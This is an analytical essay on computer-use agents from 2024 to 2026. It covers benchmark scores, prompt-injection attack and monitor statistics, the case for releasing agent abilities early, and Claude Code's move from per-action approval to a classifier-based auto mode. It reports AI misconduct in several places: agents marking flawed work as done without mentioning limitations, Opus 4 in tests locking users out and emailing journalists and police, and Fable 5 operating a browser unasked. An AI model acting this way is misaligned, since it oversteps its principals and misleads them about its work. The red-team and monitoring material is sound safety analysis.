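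When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, Claude scored 14.9% on the OSWorld benchmark using only screenshots. The next-best screenshot-only model scored 7.7%, and Anthropic put human performance at about 70 to 75%. The model behind Operator had reached 38.1% by March 2025. DevStyler reported that a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, at the top of the human range. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best overall system at 90.2%.

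These scores aren't strictly comparable. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems with the test in July 2025, and entries allow different numbers of steps. But the fixes can't plausibly account for most of a rise from 15% to 86%.

The more serious problem is that a typical task takes a person only about two minutes. XLANG Lab therefore built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

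Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original test but fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Agents often failed because they lost track of a condition, missed information that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. Trouble using the mouse rarely caused Opus 4.8 to fail. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

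Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline. That is a partial score, which gives credit for each part of a task the agent gets right, so it can't be compared with the 20.6%. Opus 4.8's partial score on the full set was 54.8%.

The best models do shorter, clearer jobs almost perfectly. Artificial Analysis found that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen, and the agents were poor at noticing these errors. Across all the models tested, agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points.

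### Why the web keeps attacking the agent

Prompt injection is a persistent problem for browser agents because what they read has to influence what they do next. A screenshot sent to the model can contain both a useful notice that a form needs a postcode and an attacker's instruction to forward the user's email.

In OpenAI's tests, 23% of 31 planted attacks on Operator succeeded, down from 62% without any safeguards. OpenAI also had a separate model watch the screen and pause the agent when it detected a possible attack. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI updated this monitor in a single day, raising its catch rate from 79% to 99% on a set of 77 attempts. The company took this as a sign that it could respond quickly. Willison was sceptical, and expected many new attacks to succeed once the rest of the world started trying. The update supports both views, since it was fast but depended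 on testers finding the attacks first.

In 2026, the success of attacks depended heavily on how many tries the attacker got. Superalign reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt against an agent operating a screen worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards on. The same model withstood every attack when it worked on restricted coding tasks, which suggests that much of the problem came from the agent's open-ended use of a screen.

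GPT-6 Astra is considerably harder to fool than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of automated attacks of this kind, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. When it allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

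Even a failure rate of 0.21% matters when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 tries would give the attacker about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice and block a persistent attacker, but anyone can put the same text on thousands of pages at almost no cost.

Asking for confirmation before acting provides a second chance to prevent damage. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without the policy that tells them when to ask. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, which was more careful without the policy, improved less, from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not measurably reduce Astra's data leaks, which stayed at a little over 4%. A purchase has an obvious last step at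 which the model can ask, but data can leak through an action as ordinary as opening a link.

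## Is it safer to release agent abilities while models are weak?

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 even though its safety staff had already identified the risk of prompt injection. In its post on the research, Anthropic explained that future models might present catastrophic risks, and that computer use might make those risks worse. The company thought it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", while models needed only what it called AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, so that it could start dealing with any problems before the stakes were too high.

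Anthropic compared releasing computer use while models were weak with adding it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. It didn't consider withholding computer use permanently, or waiting until models had passed some safety test. So the argument assumes that strong models will eventually operate computers, and is only about when they should start.

Anthropic also argued that computer use mostly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, and didn't make the model much more intelligent. The company therefore worried mainly about harms that were possible at the time.

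### What Level 2 meant

An AI Safety Level is a set of precautions that a company must take with a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect a week before the release, divides these precautions into those for deployment, which limit misuse, and those for security, which protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

At Level 2, Anthropic had to publish a description of each model, enforce its usage rules, train the model to refuse harmful requests and run automated checks for misuse. It also had to reward outsiders who reported general ways to get around its safeguards. Its security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were at this level.

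Two abilities would require stronger precautions. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it needed Level 3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Level 3 security, which had to stop nearly all thieves other than states. If a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development, it needed at least Level 3 security. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below one of these thresholds, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

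Anthropic defined these thresholds in advance, along with the consequences of crossing them. But they depend on what a model is able to do, so connecting a Level 2 model to more software doesn't in itself cross either one. Anthropic did check whether computer use increased the risks that the policy covers, and concluded that Claude still needed only Level 2. This meant that Claude was unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but it gave little information about how much damage Claude might do to one customer's files.

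### Earlier versions of the argument

OpenAI had made a broader version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, shortly before it announced plugins. The company wanted to release weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The aim was for society to face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right", and for people and governments to have time to adapt and write rules while the stakes were relatively low. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restated the argument that it is easier to prepare for superintelligence if change is gradual and there are real AI systems to think about.

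OpenAI accepted that the risks of releasing models might one day outweigh the benefits, and said it would then change its plans significantly. It didn't say what evidence would convince it that this had happened.

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, connected the argument to a view about how AI progresses. If AGI arrived suddenly, developers could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2, an early language model it initially held back. If progress is continuous, though, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that the GPT-2 decision was silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake, since a precaution can be reasonable even if nothing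 would have gone wrong without it.

A less enthusiastic version came from a commenter on Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023), a post about plugins. The commenter thought that racing to make money from AI was bad, but wrote that if companies were going to do it anyway, "I would rather they break now while stakes are low." The commenter hoped that badly broken models would teach the public how hard AI is to steer. Anthropic wanted its own staff to find and fix problems, which it could do quietly, but the commenter's argument depended on the public seeing the failures.

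### The reaction in October 2024

Much of the early reaction to computer use was about how useful it could be. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, who said it felt "like delegating a task rather than managing one". Axios also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were coming to agree that the way to make AI safe was to get it to developers and the public quickly, even though Anthropic had presented itself as the more cautious company. Axios expected both to find it harder to focus on safety as competition increased.

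TechTarget's *Anthropic adds computer use AI tool to Claude* quoted a more direct critic, Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group. Hinchcliffe thought computer use could eventually automate most of what businesses do, but said, "I don't think it's smart to release yet." He thought companies weren't ready to control the security and safety problems. Rowan Curran of Forrester, another research firm, thought computer use was less new than it looked, because businesses already had software that could move a pointer and type. That software did exist, but it mostly followed steps a person had set out in advance, whereas Claude worked out its own.

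A few companies, including Asana and DoorDash, had tried computer use before its public release. Hinchcliffe and Curran commented afterward, so their views could not have affected the decision to release it.

### Four premises

Anthropic's argument depends on four premises:

1. Strong models will get the ability sooner or later anyway.
2. Failures are cheap while models are weak.
3. The lessons carry over to stronger models.
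4. Developers can tighten access later.

There was good reason in 2024 to expect that strong models would eventually operate computers. Businesses already paid for simpler automation, and Axios reported that people believed OpenAI was working on similar technology. But the companies making this prediction also make it come true. With each release, customers see what they could have and competitors get a reason to hurry. Anthropic could reply that waiting wouldn't have stopped anyone else, and that it was better for a careful company to learn the lessons first. This reply is good on whether models would get the ability at all, but weaker on how soon they would get it and how widely companies would offer it, because one leading company can affect both.

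Early failures can still be harmful, because the damage depends heavily on what an agent can reach. A weak model with access to someone's inbox can leak the same emails as a strong one, and may be easier to trick into doing it. Failures can also harm people who never agreed to take part. But developers can do a lot to limit the harm, as Anthropic did by steering early users towards low-risk tasks. Claude was also so slow and clumsy in 2024 that few people were likely to trust it with anything important.

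Lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones, which can fail in different ways. A weak agent might click the wrong button, while a strong one might finish the job in a way nobody had thought to forbid. OpenAI describes what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post worried that the public would get used to a series of minor harms and so underestimate the risks. A third compared language models to a lead-coated sword, which damages a child's ability to learn from having it.

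Lessons from weak agents may still help with stronger ones, because many of those lessons aren't about the model. A company running a real product learns how attackers hide instructions, when to ask the user for confirmation and how fast its own staff can respond. A monitor that pauses a weak agent on a suspicious web page may also protect a stronger agent on the same page.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can, technically, restrict access later with ease, as OpenAI did when it switched off ChatGPT's browsing in 2023. Doing so is harder commercially, because customers build their work around a feature and competitors keep offering it. Companies can also weaken their safety promises. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level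 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under Level 3 without having publicly defined Level 4, although it said it had ruled out the need for Level 4 protections for that model.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm now and 100 units once models are strong. If a company waits, there is a 60% chance that strong models will get access to computers anyway, and a 20% chance of a serious failure if they do. The expected harm from waiting is 0.6 × 0.2 × 100, or 12 units.

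Early release raises the chance of access to 90%, because customers and competitors come to expect it. It also adds an expected loss of 0.2 from early failures (say, a 20% chance of one failure with a loss of 1). If the lessons from early release cut the chance of a later failure to 10%, the total expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.2, or 9.2, so early release is better. If they cut it only to 15%, the total is 13.7, and the company should have waited.

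| Choice | Chance that strong models get access | Chance of failure if they do | Cost of early failures | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 20% | 0 | 12.0 |
| Release early, good lessons | 90% | 10% | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Release early, weak lessons | 90% | 15% | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Release early, weak lessons, sometimes withdraw access | 60% | 15% | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Wait, but test privately | 60% | 15% | 0 | 9.0 |

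An early release can teach a company something useful and still be a mistake. The release makes strong models less likely to fail if they later get access, but it also makes them more likely to get it, and weak lessons don't reduce failures enough to compensate. To break even, the lessons have to cut the failure rate by about a third, to about 13%.

The harm from early failures has little effect on this comparison. If it were ten times as large, early release with good lessons would result in a harm of 11, which is still better than waiting. The chance that strong models get access matters much more. If it were 90% whatever the company did, waiting would result in a harm of 18, and early release would be better even with weak lessons. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that the ability is coming anyway.

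Being able to withdraw access also matters a lot. If the company withdrew it from strong models often enough to bring the 90% back down to 60%, even weak lessons would justify early release. But a company that waits can still learn by testing privately. If private testing cut the failure rate from 20% to 15%, the loss from waiting would be 9.0, slightly less than from early release with good lessons.

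The example leaves out the benefits of a useful product, which could be large. It also treats access as chance, though the company partly controls it. A company that cites the 60% as a reason for releasing early could lower that number by deciding not to give strong models access.

### What changed at Level 3

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post had asked how long the stakes would stay low. For computer use, they stayed low for about seven months by Anthropic's own measure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 safeguards. It said in the model's system card, its published account of the model's testing, that this was a precaution. It hadn't determined that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule it out.

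Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how separate AI models began screening users' requests and Claude's responses, blocking a narrow range of information that could help someone make biological weapons. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. None of these measures restricted what Claude could do with a mouse and keyboard.

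Anthropic kept computer use in Opus 4 and tested it for misuse and prompt injection. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic doesn't mention reconsidering whether a Level 3 model should be able to operate a computer, although it had said in a 2024 post that computer use might make the risks of such models worse.

But Anthropic had never promised such a review. The point of releasing early was to gain some experience before a more dangerous model arrived. Screening the text also fairly directly addresses the company's main concern at Level 3, which was that a model might advise a would-be weapon maker over a long series of exchanges. Anthropic applied its reasoning for early release to the safeguards themselves, turning them on early partly so that it could start improving them. It said it might turn them off again if Opus 4 proved not to need them.

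Later releases show that Anthropic can tighten access to a strong model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced two versions of one model. When users ask Fable 5 about certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

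These restrictions apply to topics and customers. Anthropic now routinely tests computer use. It reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on computer-use safety. In September 2026, it found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Fable 5.2 to all users in November, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

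By then the safety levels had also become less prominent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, puts its notes on them in an appendix. So the measure Anthropic used in 2024 to argue that the time was right was no longer central to its policy.

Gradual change makes it hard to say when it is no longer the right time to release new abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model and then decides by "vibes" whether it has crossed a threshold. He wrote of the tests on biological threats that "the frog continues to boil", and asked what result would have been high enough to cross the threshold. He agreed with Anthropic's decision on biology and thought most of its decisions of this kind were good. The problem is worse for computer use, because neither of the 2024 thresholds covered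 it.

Withdrawing computer use from a strong model might not achieve much anyway. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, described asking Fable 5 in Claude Code to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. He left the computer and came back to see the model open Firefox and go to the faulty part of the page, although he hadn't told it to control a browser and was fairly sure it couldn't. Later it opened a test page in Safari and ran a short program to find the window on the screen.

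Fable 5 could run code on Willison's computer, so it didn't need a dedicated browser tool. To keep a model like this from operating a browser, a developer would also have to restrict its ability to run code, which is most of what makes a coding agent useful. The episode also supports the premise that strong models would have worked out how to operate a browser even if Anthropic had refused to release computer use in 2024.

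### Did the defences carry over?

At first, Anthropic's stronger models were no better at resisting prompt injection. For Opus 4, the company expanded its tests to about 600 scenarios, including web browsing and managing email. In these tests, Opus 4 resisted 71% of attacks without safeguards, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and less capable model. With safeguards, which included a system that could stop the model when it detected an attack, Opus 4 resisted 89% and Sonnet 3.7 resisted 88%.

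The defences therefore protected the stronger model about as well as the weaker one, and the argument for early release depends on roughly that result. But about one attack in nine succeeded, and VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 persistent attackers could still beat Claude Opus 4.6's on-screen safeguards more than half the time.

Defenses against prompt injection improved more in browsers. After the first preview of its Chrome extension, Anthropic reported significant improvements against an in-house attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic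 also found improvements in coding and computer use.

Opus 5 may still be vulnerable, even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and real attackers can invent new methods. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Still, Anthropic's defences clearly improved as its models became stronger, which is the best evidence that lessons carry over from weaker models to stronger ones.

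There is less reason for confidence about what strong models do on their own initiative. In tests of Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model access to a command line, told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Earlier models had sometimes done this, but Opus 4 did it more readily. Seeing Claude drift from a task to look at photos of Yellowstone in 2024 would have done little to prepare developers for this behavior.

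Anthropic still relies on experience with earlier models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives that experience as one reason for thinking it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation the report lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger. If that happened, lessons from weaker models would be less reliable for the larger models, where Anthropic needs them most.

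It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic learned from releasing computer use that it could not have learned in private. It had identified prompt injection before the release, and it could have built its in-house attacker without customers. But it based its tests of malicious computer use for Opus 4 partly on real cases of harm that it had found by monitoring its models in use, and private testing could not have supplied those cases.

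## Why did coding agents stop asking permission for each action?

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it asked for approval before running each command, so a programmer couldn't leave it alone for long. By October 2026, new interactive sessions on every plan started without most of these approval requests. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that people had largely stopped reading the requests.

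### From suggesting code to running it

The first widely used AI tools for programmers only completed code. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, showed a suggested line or function in grey, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. A bad suggestion did no harm until someone ran the program.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer. Devin had a remote computer with a command line, a code editor and a browser, so it could write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Claude Code ran the same loop on the programmer's own computer, where it could use the programmer's files and credentials. OpenAI released a similar command-line tool in April 2025 and a cloud agent a month later, and called both Codex.

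Besides editing code, an agent with a command line can delete a folder, publish a private file or change a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's records, including one in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server.

### How the prompt worked, and how users got rid of it

Claude Code's original default was "purposefully conservative", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent could read files freely, but it needed approval for every file it changed and every shell command, meaning an instruction to the computer's command line. Users could also choose a looser setting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six, of which these four matter most here:

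| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands, such as copying and moving |
| Auto | Nearly everything, while a second model checks for dangerous actions |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no such check |

Many users also wrote rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had such a rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules were extremely broad. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

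A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, even though one way to turn it on was to type an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users who kept the prompts approved 93% of them, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company called this approval fatigue, meaning that people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. It pointed out that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of the prompts.

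These rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve 97%. And people reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

### What the February 2026 study measured

In its February study of real usage, Anthropic had looked at how people supervise agents. It could follow whole Claude Code sessions and measure how long the agent worked and when people stepped in. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only individual tool calls, so it had Claude classify each call in a random sample of 998,481.

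The Claude Code data showed people approving less and interrupting more. By 750 sessions, people used full automatic approval about twice as often as new users did. Meanwhile, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interpreted the data to mean that experienced users still supervise Claude, but do it by watching and stepping in. The data fit this interpretation, but could also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The comparison covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

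Interrupting also serves a different purpose from approving. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption can save an hour of wasted work, but it is unlikely to stop a command that deletes a database in under a second.

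Claude also stopped on its own, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Most of its stops were to settle questions about the work, such as which approach to take, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

The study's figures for other companies' agents were fairly reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

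But 0.8% is one action in 125, and a busy agent can take 125 actions quickly. The figure for human involvement is also an upper limit. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, the calls labeled as having no human involvement were nearly always labeled correctly, but some of those labeled as having a human involved had none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex, where supervision was harder.

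The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample than agents that make few. Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the work later, and it couldn't always tell a real action from a test. Some of the riskiest-looking activity was probably security testing.

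Anthropic also saw an "overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how difficult a task is and the second measures how long the model ran. METR's estimate was also for a 50% success rate, so people would still have reason to check the model's work on tasks that long.

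### A second model takes over the approvals

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an alternative to users approving every action or none. A separate AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews risky actions instead of the user.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude tries to delete a group of them from a server that colleagues share. As Anthropic described the system in March, the request would go through these steps:

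1. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a review, because programmers can usually undo such edits. A deletion on a server isn't one of these, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.
3. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
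4. If the quick check flags the action, the model reviews it again and reasons through the decision.
5. The classifier blocks the deletion, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic withheld Claude's explanations from the classifier so that they couldn't sway it toward a bad decision. It also withheld files and web pages, which makes instructions planted in them less likely to reach the classifier. Another system scans that material for planted instructions before Claude reads it. But without this information, if Claude names a job to cancel, the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude looked the name up or made it up.

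With the second review, the system blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the quick check alone let through 6.6% of dangerous actions, and the full process let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

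In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved each action. The company said it was meant for people who skipped permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

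### From an option to the default

At first only customers on the Team plan could use auto mode. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve its use. Anthropic added auto mode to the Pro plan in May and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the next week.

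In August Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through its API or another company's cloud, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within a month, but did so about three weeks late. According to Claude Code's changelog, from 28 September sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code started in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless someone had chosen another setting.

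Enterprise defaults for Claude Code have also moved away from Manual mode, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's current instructions, organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do automated runs with no permission mode set. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. In Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic leaves automatic approval off by default for new tasks on Enterprise plans, though members can select it.

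The change of default mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode. Their next session started in auto mode, with a notice, while Claude Code offered the switch at most once to people who had made bypass mode their default. Some of the people moved to auto mode had written such broad rules that it gave them more protection than before, because it sets those rules aside. But the group also included everyone who was still reading the prompts, and Anthropic had said in March that auto mode might be a step backwards for them.

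Vonk (2026) raised a similar concern in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. Vonk had chosen auto mode in June and accepted responsibility for the results, but pointed out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

In March, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, it said in its instructions that auto mode didn't need isolation, although a sandbox would add protection.

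### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

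The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
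| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had used both checks and stopped whenever either one objected, it would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) with auto mode alone and 143 with the human check alone. Adding the human check to auto mode would have blocked only six more commands.

The commands that auto mode's classifier missed were mostly hard for people to catch too. People blocked only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked.

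Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rates are. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers approved roughly five out of six clearly dangerous commands. Either the prompts were hard to judge or the testers didn't much care what happened.

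### How far the evidence goes

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working outside their own projects on a computer set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully, though perhaps not after approving many of them that day. The experiment compares auto mode with habitual clicking by people who had little at stake, not with a careful engineer's review of changes to a live system. Anthropic still advises people to review such high-stakes changes themselves.

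Anthropic was also measuring its own product, which it had commercial reasons to promote. It said that Team and Enterprise customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, and that auto mode made it more practical to leave the company's newer models running for hours. Some of that 25% may be because keen users, who probably produce more anyway, were more likely to choose auto mode.

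Data from people's own work are consistent with the experiment's result. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their modes, perhaps to suit different tasks, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. A mode that produced more false alarms would have a lower percentage without being any safer.

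Apollo Research, an outside tester, spent two weeks planting artificial attacks in records of real coding work and gave Anthropic examples that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

To test auto mode against prompt injection, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

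The same test included OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar feature called Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The automated reviewer made a large difference for this model, which was easier to fool. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the results may already have been out of date.

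### Replace the reviewer or redesign the question?

The evidence very strongly supports adding a classifier. The case for removing the person is mainly that dozens of interruptions a day aren't worth having if they catch almost nothing. Anthropic had already made a general version of this argument in its February study, where it opposed rules requiring a person to approve every action. It thought such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

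That is a good argument against asking about everything, but it doesn't show that people are bad at answering every permission request. Anthropic's experiment didn't include testers who saw only a few prompts, each with a plain explanation of what might go wrong. People may treat one such prompt a day very differently from the fiftieth request of the morning.

Asking the user about every suspicious action probably wouldn't work. The quick check flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so a user would still get about 850 unnecessary prompts per 10,000 harmless actions, enough to bring back the habit of clicking through them. Asking only when the classifier detects a serious danger but would allow the action based on vague consent looks more promising. The classifier's most common mistake on real cases is to treat the user as having agreed to something dangerous, and only the user knows whether they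 did. Anthropic didn't report trying to ask the user in Claude Code. It said it had tried to fix these mistakes by rewording the classifier's instructions, but hadn't found a version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Sandboxes are another way to avoid asking permission, because they limit what a bad command can reach. Anthropic considers them safe but troublesome, because someone has to configure each new ability, and work that needs the network breaks the isolation.

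Anthropic has removed most of its permission prompts, but it has also redesigned some. In auto mode, Claude Code still asks permission the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project. Users can also require a prompt for particular commands. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve a command that auto mode blocked if the command is too long to read in full on the screen.

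Even a well-designed permission prompt needs someone there to answer it. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. In September, Anthropic changed the prompt that appears in auto mode before certain especially dangerous deletions. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code now refuses the deletion and tells Claude to rewrite the command, so that an unattended session can continue.

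## How did assistants become background agents with memory?

At the start of 2025, ChatGPT did nothing until a user sent it a message. A year later, people were running agents that started every half hour, checked their owners' email and saved notes for the next run. Developers had made this possible by letting agents start without a new message and keep information between runs.

### What starts the agent

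In January 2025, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users scheduled tasks. A user could ask for a news summary every morning, and OpenAI's servers would send the request to the model at that time, as if the user had just typed it. That September, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which chose the topics itself and researched them overnight, based on a user's past chats and, with permission, their email and calendar.

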